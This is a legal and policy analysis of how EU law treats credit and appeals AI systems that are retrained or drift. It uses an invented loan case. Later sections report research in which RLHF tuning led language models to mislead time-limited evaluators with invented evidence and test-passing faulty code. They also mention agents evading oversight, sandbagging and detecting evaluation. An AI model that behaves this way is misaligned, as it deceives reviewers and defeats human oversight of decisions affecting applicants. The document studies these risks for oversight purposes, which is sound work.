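In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses a system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider says the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario's criterion supports the clinicians, because the fairness constraints and the new explanations altered the system's commitments. The provider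 could defend its claim only by showing that it had set out these changes in advance.

Ferrario argues that the AI Act already works much like this, with the intended purpose as the function and the technical requirements as the profile. The Act has no equivalent of the overall level, and he recommends that providers report it in a standard form.

The criterion is too strict if applied literally, since a rise in accuracy from 80% to 80.1% would create a new system. Using the broad levels that Ferrario and Hatherley use in their work on disclosing updates would avoid this. A single summary figure can also hide harm to a small group, such as the invented bank's applicants over 65, so an investigator should ask for the separate measurements behind it.

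Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The provider in his example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions, and an authority that finds a fault at one must decide whether the finding applies to the others. He argues that the Act gives no criterion for deciding when stand-alone systems, which include credit models, are the same. If two banks use version 7 with different thresholds and customers, an investigator should test it at both before extending a finding from one to the other.

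### Agents that drift without a release

An AI agent can change without a new version being released. Nannini and colleagues treat such changes differently depending on what the provider anticipated. If an agent picks from a documented set of tools or looks up documents, this is not a modification as long as the provider foresaw and tested it. If the agent updates its own model from use, the change may be substantial unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent combines tools in unexpected ways, builds up memory that changes its behaviour, widens its own task or learns to evade oversight.

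They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements, because a provider has to show that its system stays within the assessed limits. If the provider can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation in the agent's answers, it doesn't know whether the agent has left those limits. It then can't show that accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight are adequate, so it isn't allowed to supply the agent.

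They add that the Act's idea of modification comes from product law, which was written with separate software updates in mind. When an agent changes a little every day, there is no obvious date on which to repeat the assessment.

The argument holds for drift that nobody can detect, but a provider may be able to detect drift that it can't explain. Suppose the invented appeals agent recommends upholding 60% of refusals. If the bank runs the March and June states of the agent on 100 test files each, chance alone could make the two rates differ by about 14 points. With 1,000 files each, that falls to about 4 points, so the bank could notice a shift of 5 points and suspend the agent, even if nobody could say which stored memory had caused it.

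Such tests detect changes only in the situations they include. The appeals agent reads a file and writes a draft, so a thousand varied files cover most of its work. An agent that can send emails, move money and search databases may change in situations nobody thought to test. The conclusion is therefore strong for agents with wide access and lasting memory, but weaker for an agent with one narrow task.

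The requirements for listed uses such as credit scoring don't apply until December 2027, so Nannini and colleagues also overstate their conclusion by calling it the current legal position.

Their minimum for compliance is nevertheless practical. The provider would save the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds that trigger a review, and write down how it decides whether a change is substantial.

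### Change plans for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, lets a manufacturer seek approval for a device and future changes to it in the same application. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new approval. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) compare this arrangement with the AI Act in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*.

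A plan may cover new types of scanner, retraining on new data, or a small extension such as use in another group of patients. It must not change the device's intended use or introduce new risks, particularly ones that would move the device into a different risk category.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 but had authorised devices with them before then. An early example, from February 2020, was software that guides users through a heart ultrasound. An approved plan doesn't mean a device learns by itself. AI devices authorised up to 2024 were generally "locked", so they changed only when the manufacturer released a new version, and there is no well-known example of one that learned continuously while in use. An investigator relying on the comparison should check the FDA's public list for later devices.

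Updates were also rare. González and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. They blame slow and expensive re-approval, which kept obsolete models in use. This figure predates the final guidance, so it can't show whether the plans have helped.

According to González and colleagues, neither the US guidance nor the AI Act settles what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. They want manufacturers to specify in advance how to weigh different measurements and what to do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. A credit vendor needs the same kind of rules for a new version that is better for applicants of some ages and worse for others.

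The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device changes, while a credit vendor under the AI Act approves its own. The vendor's plan is therefore weaker evidence that a change was safe, at least until an authority has examined it.

### Testing an agent's changes to itself

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a way to control software that proposes its own changes. In a simulated compliance check in a credit pipeline, an agent received alerts about customers and had to flag or clear each one, based on the alert type and a company's ownership. Partway through, the rule changed, and the agent began to flag too many customers. Software then proposed edits to the agent's instructions, its use of tools and the way its components were combined, while the underlying model was meant to stay fixed.

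Each proposal had to pass an automatic check, or gate, which used past cases relabelled under the new rule. For the type of error that prompted the proposal, let b be the number of cases the edit corrects, c the number it newly gets wrong, and n the number of cases in which that error is possible. The net improvement is

g = (b − c) / n

The gate accepted an edit only if g was positive with 95% confidence and the edit made the agent wrong on no more than 0.5% of the cases it had previously decided correctly.

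In one case, the software proposed that the agent stop flagging customers on official sanctions-type lists, and the gate rejected the change. Among 4,561 cases, the change would have corrected 287 false alarms and created 4 new ones, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, because the agent would have cleared customers it should flag.

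In 90 simulated runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the admitted changes increased errors on past cases held back for checking. Akhtyamov ran the same software with a simpler check, which admitted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. The simpler check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

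The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of cleared ones. The software therefore got feedback on most false alarms but few missed cases, so it reduced the recorded errors by flagging fewer customers. A lender has the opposite problem, since it learns which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. A credit model with a similar check would tend to refuse more people.

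The gate also rejected correct repairs. When it used past cases labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. Even with the right labels, it blocked the correct repair in half of the runs with the largest structural rule change. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% solved this without admitting a harmful change.

These results provide little evidence about real lending, because the data were synthetic, neither the agent nor the software proposing changes was a language model, and the list of possible edits always contained the right repair. Akhtyamov concedes that finding no harmful admissions is weak evidence, because the held-back cases closely resembled those the gate used. The study also had no data on age, sex or ethnicity, so it can't show whether such a gate would protect older applicants. It does show how a provider could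 turn a vague promise to adapt into a pre-determined change, by writing the permitted edits and the admission rule into its documentation before supplying the system.

### Broad plans and narrow plans

CERRE points out that providers choose how broadly to define their original assessment, and that this choice affects who has to reassess later. A broad definition lets a provider respond quickly when the economy changes or a model becomes less accurate, but it may also excuse almost any change. A provider that reserves the right to "update the model as needed to maintain performance" can describe any later version as foreseen.

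An investigator can see at once whether a narrow plan covered a version, but the plan may exclude useful repairs, like the correct change that Akhtyamov's gate rejected. A vendor that faces a new assessment for every small improvement may also leave an outdated model running, which would harm the applicants it refuses.

The better arrangement is for a vendor to allow itself new data, new settings and even a different type of model, as long as each version passes the same tests for accuracy, treatment of age groups and feedback. This fits the wording of Article 43(4), which requires the provider to determine changes in performance as well as changes in the system. An authority could also check it fairly easily.

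Small changes can still add up. If the vendor compares each version only with the one before and allows a difference of 2 points in the refusal rate, twelve monthly updates could raise the rate by 24 points without breaking the plan. CERRE suggests a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though it says regulators should weigh the extra burden. For a credit model, the check is worth requiring because the burden is modest: the vendor can run version 1 and the latest version on the same files.

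### The loan case

Suppose the vendor first supplied version 1 in September 2028, so the AI Act's duties apply. Version 7 refused the applicant in March 2029. The vendor's plan provides for monthly retraining with the same inputs and requires overall accuracy of at least 78%. It sets no limits for age groups and doesn't mention feedback. The investigator runs versions 1, 7 and 10 on the same 300 past applications from people over 65.

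| Version | Overall accuracy | Refusals among 300 applicants over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assessed by the vendor) | 80% | 72 (24%) |
| 7 (March) | 80% | 75 (25%) |
| 10 (June) | 81% | 120 (40%) |

Version 10 falls outside the exception because the vendor didn't determine in advance that refusals of older applicants could rise by 16 points, even though it planned the retraining and every version meets its accuracy limit. Because of the rise, the vendor's tests on version 1 no longer show that the system meets the requirements on data governance and accuracy. The rise doesn't prove discrimination, since older applicants might have become riskier. On the reading of "affected" set out above, version 10 is a substantial modification, and the vendor needed a new assessment before releasing it. If the interest-rate loop helped to cause the rise, the missing measures under Article 15(4) strengthen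 that finding.

The March refusal used version 7, which treats older applicants almost exactly as version 1 did, so the vendor didn't need a new assessment for that version unless other measurements had changed by March. The applicant can still challenge the refusal on other grounds, such as a wrong income figure or a missing explanation. But if the bank reruns the application on version 10 during the June appeal, it relies on a version that lacked a required assessment. The Act doesn't make a loan decision void for that reason, but the bank would be unwise to defend the March refusal with version 10's score.

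The responsible party would be different if the vendor's model had stayed the same and the bank had raised the approval threshold. The change would be foreseen if the new threshold was within the range that the vendor assessed. If not, the bank might have made a substantial modification and become the provider.

The investigator has to judge the appeals agent separately. If its supplier assessed it as a high-risk tool for judging creditworthiness, the investigator can compare its June drafts with that assessment. The supplier's plan to tune it on reviewers' approval would cover the tuning, but not an unforeseen fall in how often its recommendations agree with an independent panel. If the supplier sold it only for summarising letters, there was no conformity assessment to compare the drafts with, and the investigator has to go back to whether the bank gave it a high-risk purpose.

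## Explaining, contesting and reviewing a decision after the system has changed

A finding that version 10 needed a new assessment doesn't explain why version 7 refused an applicant. Suppose the hypothetical bank told her in March that she would have been approved with €200 more monthly income. She works extra hours, raises her monthly income from €2,400 to €2,600, and appeals in June with new payslips. The bank runs her file through version 10, which approves otherwise identical applicants only if they earn at least €2,750, and refuses her again.

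The March explanation was accurate, and she did what it implied. Several EU laws give her rights against the bank at this point, but none specifies which version of the model the bank must explain or use.

### What the bank has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The leading ruling on those words is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

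The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency can't meet this demand by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It must give an explanation even if the system is complex. If the real assessment differed from the one it had disclosed, the agency must also explain the difference. The Court's main reason was that people who don't understand a decision can't effectively contest it.

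The judgment doesn't discuss retraining, but "actually applied" most naturally refers to the version that processed the person's data. If a bank uses version 7 to refuse someone and then explains version 10 to her, it describes a calculation that didn't produce her result. The Austrian court suspected Dun & Bradstreet of something close to this.

An expert in CK's case had proposed that the agency make such explanations checkable by disclosing a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated under the same rule. The Court left the authority or court to weigh access to other people's data case by case. In the loan case, no rule lasts twelve months, so a similar check would have to use other applicants from March.

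If an employee made the decision with the help of a score, the applicant may need the EU AI Act's *Article 86* instead. It covers most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The doubts about its start date affect any claim made before December 2027.

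For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may make Article 86 largely redundant. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review of the decision. That wording avoids most disputes over whether a decision was "solely" automated.

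### Human intervention and the right to contest

If the bank relied on the applicant's consent, or on the decision being necessary for a contract, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it to at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If a law authorised the automated decision, that law must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22 doesn't specify whether the reviewer should consider the applicant's March or June finances, or what she would have to show to win. The bank normally has one month to respond, as it does for access requests, so if it retrains its model monthly, it will often be using a newer version by the time it answers, even when it meets the deadline.

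EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, fears that human intervention would become a formality under the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the proposed changes. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament has yet to adopt its own.

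### Why version 10 can't explain the March refusal

If the bank generates a new explanation in June by running the applicant's March file through version 10, it would tell her that she had needed €350 more income, when €200 would have been enough. The reasons can also change. If version 10 gives more weight to open credit lines, the bank may cite them even though they hardly mattered in March, and she would then contest the wrong point.

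An explanation from the current version can also hide a mistake. Suppose instead that the bank misread a payslip in March and the applicant was already earning €2,600. With the correct figure, version 7 would have approved her. Version 10 refuses applicants with that income, so a reviewer who used it would conclude that the misread payslip had made no difference.

The simplest safeguard is to generate the explanation on the day of the decision and store it with the version number. The investigator should still check it against version 7, because a stored explanation may have been wrong when it was generated.

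### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

The bank's March letter contains a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in a person's data that would have led to a different decision. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, define it as the solution to a search. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered version of them, c(x, x′) the effort of getting from one to the other, and L̂ the model's decision, with 1 for approval. The explanation is the x′ that achieves

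min c(x, x′) subject to L̂(x′) = 1

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court accepted that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't always offer recourse, meaning something a person could do to get a different decision. Ferrario describes a hospital system that would have given a patient high priority if the patient had been ten years older and had an illness-severity score below four. This explanation may help a doctor question the system, but the patient can't act on it.

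The March letter describes only what version 7 would have done in March, and it stays true even if every later version rejects the applicant at €2,600. Few applicants would read it that way, because people can sometimes earn more, which makes the letter look like recourse. If the income needed for approval had moved by up to €150 between recent versions, the bank could have told her so, and she could have decided whether the extra hours were worth the risk.

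### Advice that fails because people follow it

Recourse can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. König and colleagues cite earlier studies in which recourse stopped working after ordinary changes in the population, and others in which just retraining the model on the same data invalidated it. They study advice that fails because many people follow it and the developer then retrains the model on their data.

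Their main example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that suitable candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Studying for a degree makes people better programmers, whereas GitHub activity is an effect of skill, since good programmers tend to publish code. If the company advises refused applicants to be more active on GitHub, some will use tools that post automatically, and activity will stop indicating skill. The retrained model will then give activity no weight, and the company will refuse the people who followed its advice.

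König and colleagues compare three ways of choosing advice:

- Counterfactual explanations look for the easiest change in the data that the current model would accept.
- Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that would probably lead the current model to approve the person, taking into account how one change affects others.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the easiest action that would probably make the person qualified.

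The first two can recommend changing an effect, such as GitHub activity, because that is often the easiest way to get a favorable decision from the model. The third recommends changing only causes.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The advice may tell people to change an effect of the outcome. Or the model or the advice may have relied on such an effect to select who should do what, which can invalidate even good advice.

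In their example of the second problem, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. Among applicants without one, it rejects those with no GitHub activity, who are the less independent workers, and advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18% of them become qualified.

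Suppose the company then retrains the model on 1,000 records. Of these, 200 come from people who followed the advice and got a degree, and only about 36 of them are qualified. Another 400 come from people who had a degree all along, of whom 220 are qualified. In total, about 256 of the 600 people with degrees are qualified, or 43%. Because this is below half, the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree, including the 400 who already had one.

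This second problem disappears if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh for each decision, as when a patient's daily mood depends on the weather. It also disappears if the data before and after the change give the same information about those influences, as in many simple models where random variation is added to the result. In both cases, advice that changes only causes stays valid after retraining, but advice that changes effects may still fail.

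König and colleagues tested the methods on five kinds of simulated data and a college admissions dataset. A third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice. On the admissions data, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% after retraining if the advice came from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. Under the improvement-focused method, acceptance rates stayed the same in every setting.

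The size of the drop depends on choices König and colleagues made. They set the costs so that changing an effect was always the more attractive option, and they simulated how applicants would respond, even on the admissions data. A bank whose applicants mostly ignore its letters would see a much smaller drop. The improvement-focused method also requires knowing what causes repayment, which a lender may not know.

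Their recommendation is still sound for lenders, who should advise only changes that make an applicant more likely to repay. Earning more usually has that effect, but closing credit lines may not. If hundreds of refused applicants close theirs, the next version of the model will give that change less weight. Even advice to earn more can become outdated. If most people who follow it work temporary overtime and lose that income after a few months, the retrained model will treat an income of €2,600 as weaker evidence that an applicant will repay.

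One applicant's extra €200 can't have changed version 10, and the invented bank may have raised its cut-off. König and colleagues assume a fixed cut-off, so their results don't cover that case. To separate the effect of a new cut-off from that of the vendor's retraining, the investigator can run version 10 with the March cut-off. If it approves her at €2,600, the bank's new cut-off caused the second refusal. If it still refuses her, the retraining is enough to explain it.

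### Which version to use on appeal

The bank can respond to the June appeal by rerunning version 7, applying version 10, or having a person make a new decision. Either version can be run with either income, so there are four possible runs, and each would be used to answer a different question.

| | March income (€2,400) | June income (€2,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | Refused. The bank applied its March model correctly | Approved. The March explanation was accurate |
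| Version 10 | Refused. This says nothing about whether the March refusal was correct | Refused. A new applicant with her finances would get the same answer |

Rerunning version 7 on the March data, with any errors corrected, is the right way to judge the original refusal. It holds the bank to the standard it applied to everyone else that month, and it fits the Court's insistence on what the organisation actually applied. But it can reveal only errors in the data or the processing. If version 7 was unfair to people with irregular incomes, a rerun will repeat the unfairness. A rerun is also possible only if the bank or the vendor has kept the model.

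The argument for using version 10 is that the bank is deciding whether to lend now. In the figures used earlier, version 10 is slightly more accurate overall. The Consumer Credit Directive also allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a bank can't ignore good evidence that she won't. If version 10 would approve someone whom version 7 refused, few applicants would object to its use.

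Using it to refuse her is harder to justify. Her chances would then depend on how long the bank takes to hear the appeal, which the bank partly controls, and an appeal about a mistake can become a new application under stricter terms. In the invented case, version 10 also lacked a required assessment, so its result deserves even less weight.

A fresh decision by a person comes closest to the wording of Article 22(3). A reviewer can consider facts that neither version received, such as a permanent contract that starts next month, and can depart from both scores. The drawbacks are cost and inconsistency. Two reviewers may decide the same file differently, and an applicant who appeals may be judged by a more generous standard than one who doesn't. A reviewer who sees version 10's score first may also give it too much weight.

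These responses work best in sequence. The bank should first rerun version 7 on the corrected March file. If the result is an approval, the March refusal was wrong, and the bank should grant the loan regardless of version 10's output, unless the applicant's finances have since worsened so much that a loan would harm her. In that case, a corrected record and compensation would be better. If the result is still a refusal, a person should decide based on her June finances, with version 10's score and the March letter among the evidence.

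The investigator can then ask the reviewer for written reasons that identify the version and data behind each score. A reply such as "We have reviewed your case and our decision is unchanged" would not show whether anyone had examined what happened in March.

### Honouring an explanation for a fixed period

The March letter raises a separate problem, because an applicant may have followed it in good faith even if the original refusal was correct. A bank could promise to honour such explanations for a fixed period, much as some lenders hold a quoted mortgage rate. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires this. The letter might bind the bank under national contract or consumer law if it reads as a promise. Courts in many countries also protect people who rely on clear assurances from a public agency.

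For the invented applicant, a six-month promise made on 10 March would mean approval at €2,600 until 10 September, provided her other circumstances hadn't materially worsened. The bank would only need to record the promised terms in her file, and wouldn't have to keep version 7 running.

The cost can be modest. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 people in March, 100 of them return within six months having made the stated change, and the newer version would refuse 40 of those 100. The bank lends to the 40 anyway. If 10 default at a loss of €3,000 each and 30 repay at a profit of €750 each, the bank loses €30,000 and earns €22,500, so the promise costs it €7,500 for a month's refusals. The promise could become much more expensive in a sharp recession, and would need an exception for that case.

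If the bank promised approval to anyone who closed two credit lines, people could game the promise by closing them the day before reapplying and opening new ones a week later. The promise should therefore cover changes that improve the ability to repay and that the bank can verify, such as a higher regular income.

Banks might also respond by writing vaguer letters. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* limits this, because an explanation too vague to contest isn't "meaningful", but a bank could still explain the decision without naming a figure. A regulator that wants both precise explanations and a period of validity would probably have to require them together.

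### The case for a right to contest

The GDPR gives people a right to contest decisions but doesn't describe how a contest should work. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt a similar individual right, modelled on due process, the principle that people should be heard before or after an authority makes a serious decision about them. They observe that American proposals had focused on checking systems in advance and governing them as a whole. They want to add individual challenges, partly because a hearing can correct errors and partly because it treats the person with respect.

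They sort contestation procedures along two scales. The first runs from detailed rules to a broad standard whose details organisations decide for themselves. The second runs from guaranteeing only a process to establishing substantive rights that determine when the challenger should win.

Article 22(3) is a broad standard that guarantees only a process. This lets it cover different kinds of decisions, but when a system changes every month, it also lets the organisation choose which version, data and test to use in a review. A more detailed rule could require the bank to review a decision using the version that made it. A substantive right could require the bank to reverse a refusal whenever that version, given correct data, would have approved the applicant. Such rules could work for lending because its decisions are numerous and similar enough. They would be less suitable for a school's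 decision about a pupil, which depends more on judgement.

### Few people use these rights

Many people don't know there is anything to contest. In *The Inscrutable Code*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) count at least 55 automated systems that the UK government has used, and note that people often learn about one only after something has gone wrong or become controversial. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), written with Michael Veale, Edwards warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on explanations that most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use.

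Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires organisations to publish how many people contest automated decisions or how many succeed, so an investigator should ask the bank for its own figures. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals by private Medicare plans, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals.

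The figures suggest that a low appeal rate is poor evidence that decisions are correct. They don't show that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Also, not all of the decisions were automated.

Patterns are also hard to see when few people appeal. If 12% of the invented bank's refused applicants over 65 appeal, the monthly number of appeals rises from about 9 under version 7 to about 14 under version 10. Counts that small often differ by five by chance, so the bank could easily miss a large change.

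A feedback loop is even harder to detect from complaints. In the interest-rate example, an applicant's data and score may both be correct, and nothing in her file shows that the bank's earlier decisions helped make people like her look risky. Comparing versions of the system can reveal this, but neither Article 15 nor Article 22 gives applicants a right to demand such a comparison.

### What complaints can still do

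Defenders of individual rights can reply that one complaint may change the rules for everyone. CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract led to a ruling that courts throughout the EU must follow. But that ruling came in February 2025, more than five years after an Austrian court decided in her favour in October 2019. A model retrained monthly would have gone through over 60 versions in that time.

Complaints also create dated records. If 40 people followed the bank's March letters and version 10 refused them, an appeal rate of 12% would produce about five complaints. Five complaints describing the same broken expectation are specific enough to make a supervisor ask for both versions, unlike the small rise in appeals from older applicants. But the connection would be hidden if the bank filed them all under "credit refusal" instead of recording the version and the reason for each complaint.

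A complaint can also bring in the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, which has stronger powers. Under the July 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act, the office can order a company to explain its system and retain relevant data. This power covers a system built on a general-purpose model if the system's provider also developed the model, with some exceptions, including certain systems provided by financial institutions. It could apply to the hypothetical appeals agent if the agent's supplier built the underlying language model, but probably not to the vendor's credit model.

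Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose making algorithm audits part of the duty of candour, which requires UK public bodies to give a court the relevant facts when somebody challenges their decisions. One person's case could then put evidence about the whole system before a judge. A private bank generally has no such duty, so an applicant would depend on a regulator or ordinary court disclosure for that evidence.

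Refused applicants could also pool the answers to their access requests and look for patterns. The Council's position on the GDPR might complicate this. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position would let an organisation treat requests as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when a person sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. A campaign in which each applicant asks once for a genuine reason should not count as excessive, though a bank might argue that it does.

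In the loan case, the investigator can use the applicant's complaint to start a wider check. The bank should be able to find every March letter that named an income figure and identify which recipients later reached that figure and reapplied. Running their new applications through versions 7 and 10 would show how many people the bank refused after they had done what its letter described, including those who never complained.

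## Checking whether oversight works on a system that responds to it

A human review protects a refused applicant only if the reviewer notices when the AI agent's draft is wrong. In the invented loan case, the bank's reviewers also supply the ratings the agent learns from. Tuning on those ratings can make the drafts harder for reviewers to fault without making them right more often. An investigator may be able to confirm from the bank's log that a review took place, but also has to find out whether such reviews catch mistakes.

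### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14, which applies to credit scoring from December 2027. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
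- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as a bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, but a bank that allows four minutes per appeal would struggle to show that it gives the necessary support. A bank can satisfy its separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, but that concession doesn't cover the duty to assign suitable overseers.

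Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to separately verify a result only for remote biometric identification, so one reviewer is enough for a loan appeal. It also requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. A reviewer can complete a course on it and still accept nearly every draft the system produces.

The Act sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether people press an override button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists. The technical standard on oversight could have settled how much testing is enough, but it was still a working draft in early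 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. They also identify reinforcement learning as a specific risk under Article 14, because it can lead an agent to evade oversight.

### What the code of practice asks of tests

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

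Providers that sign the code promise to run tests that are reproducible and have external validity, meaning the results also hold outside the test. The test conditions must match the model's expected conditions of use, for example by giving it the same tools. Providers must also minimise the risk that the model behaves deceptively during tests, including by sandbagging, or performing worse than it can. Qualified outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, and monitoring continues after release.

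The code covers models, not the systems that companies build with them. The supplier of the hypothetical appeals agent could use a model that had passed every test under the code without anyone having checked how well the agent judges loan appeals.

Article 14 and the code both depend on the assumption that a system's behaviour under observation predicts its behaviour in use. The code's drafters saw that this assumption could fail, since they listed a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the possible sources of risk. Article 14 has no similar warning and relies on overseers to notice anomalies, which is difficult if the system's outputs have adapted to what those overseers tend to notice.

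### How tuning can reward persuasion

Developers often tune language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how it scores on the automatic reward that stands in for that person during training. Training raises the reward. Approval tends to rise too, because the reward approximates it, but correctness rises only as far as people can recognise it.

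Suppose the appeals agent makes two kinds of mistake. It sometimes misstates an applicant's income, which reviewers spot because the payslip is in the file. It also sometimes cites a lending rule that doesn't exist, which reviewers rarely look up. Tuning on acceptance penalises the first kind but not the second. If drafts that cite a rule also sound more authoritative, tuning may even produce more invented rules. This can happen without the agent intending to mislead anyone.

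### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using 250 questions for each. In one, a small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, a different small model wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten minutes per program.

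| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Human error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
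| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the models misled people far less often.

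They also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. A supplier's claim that its detector catches planted deception is therefore weak evidence that it would catch misleading drafts that arise from ordinary tuning.

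### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and was rewarded for a good argument, it had little to learn except how to argue.

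Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, general chatbot preferences. They restored the passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

The missing text can't fully explain the original result. When the researchers cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the exploitation didn't return. They ran no new training on the programming task, where the software had cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

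The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that companies with limited computing power also cut long texts, and that real reviewers often can't check a long document in the time they have. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a picture of poor practice, but a weaker one of the claim that standard practice produces the same effect. The size of the increases in the table is weak evidence about a well-run system.

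Given this dispute, an investigator could check whether the bank's agent works from shortened files and whether reviewers rate its drafts without opening the applicant's documents. Either practice would recreate the conditions that Chandna and colleagues criticised.

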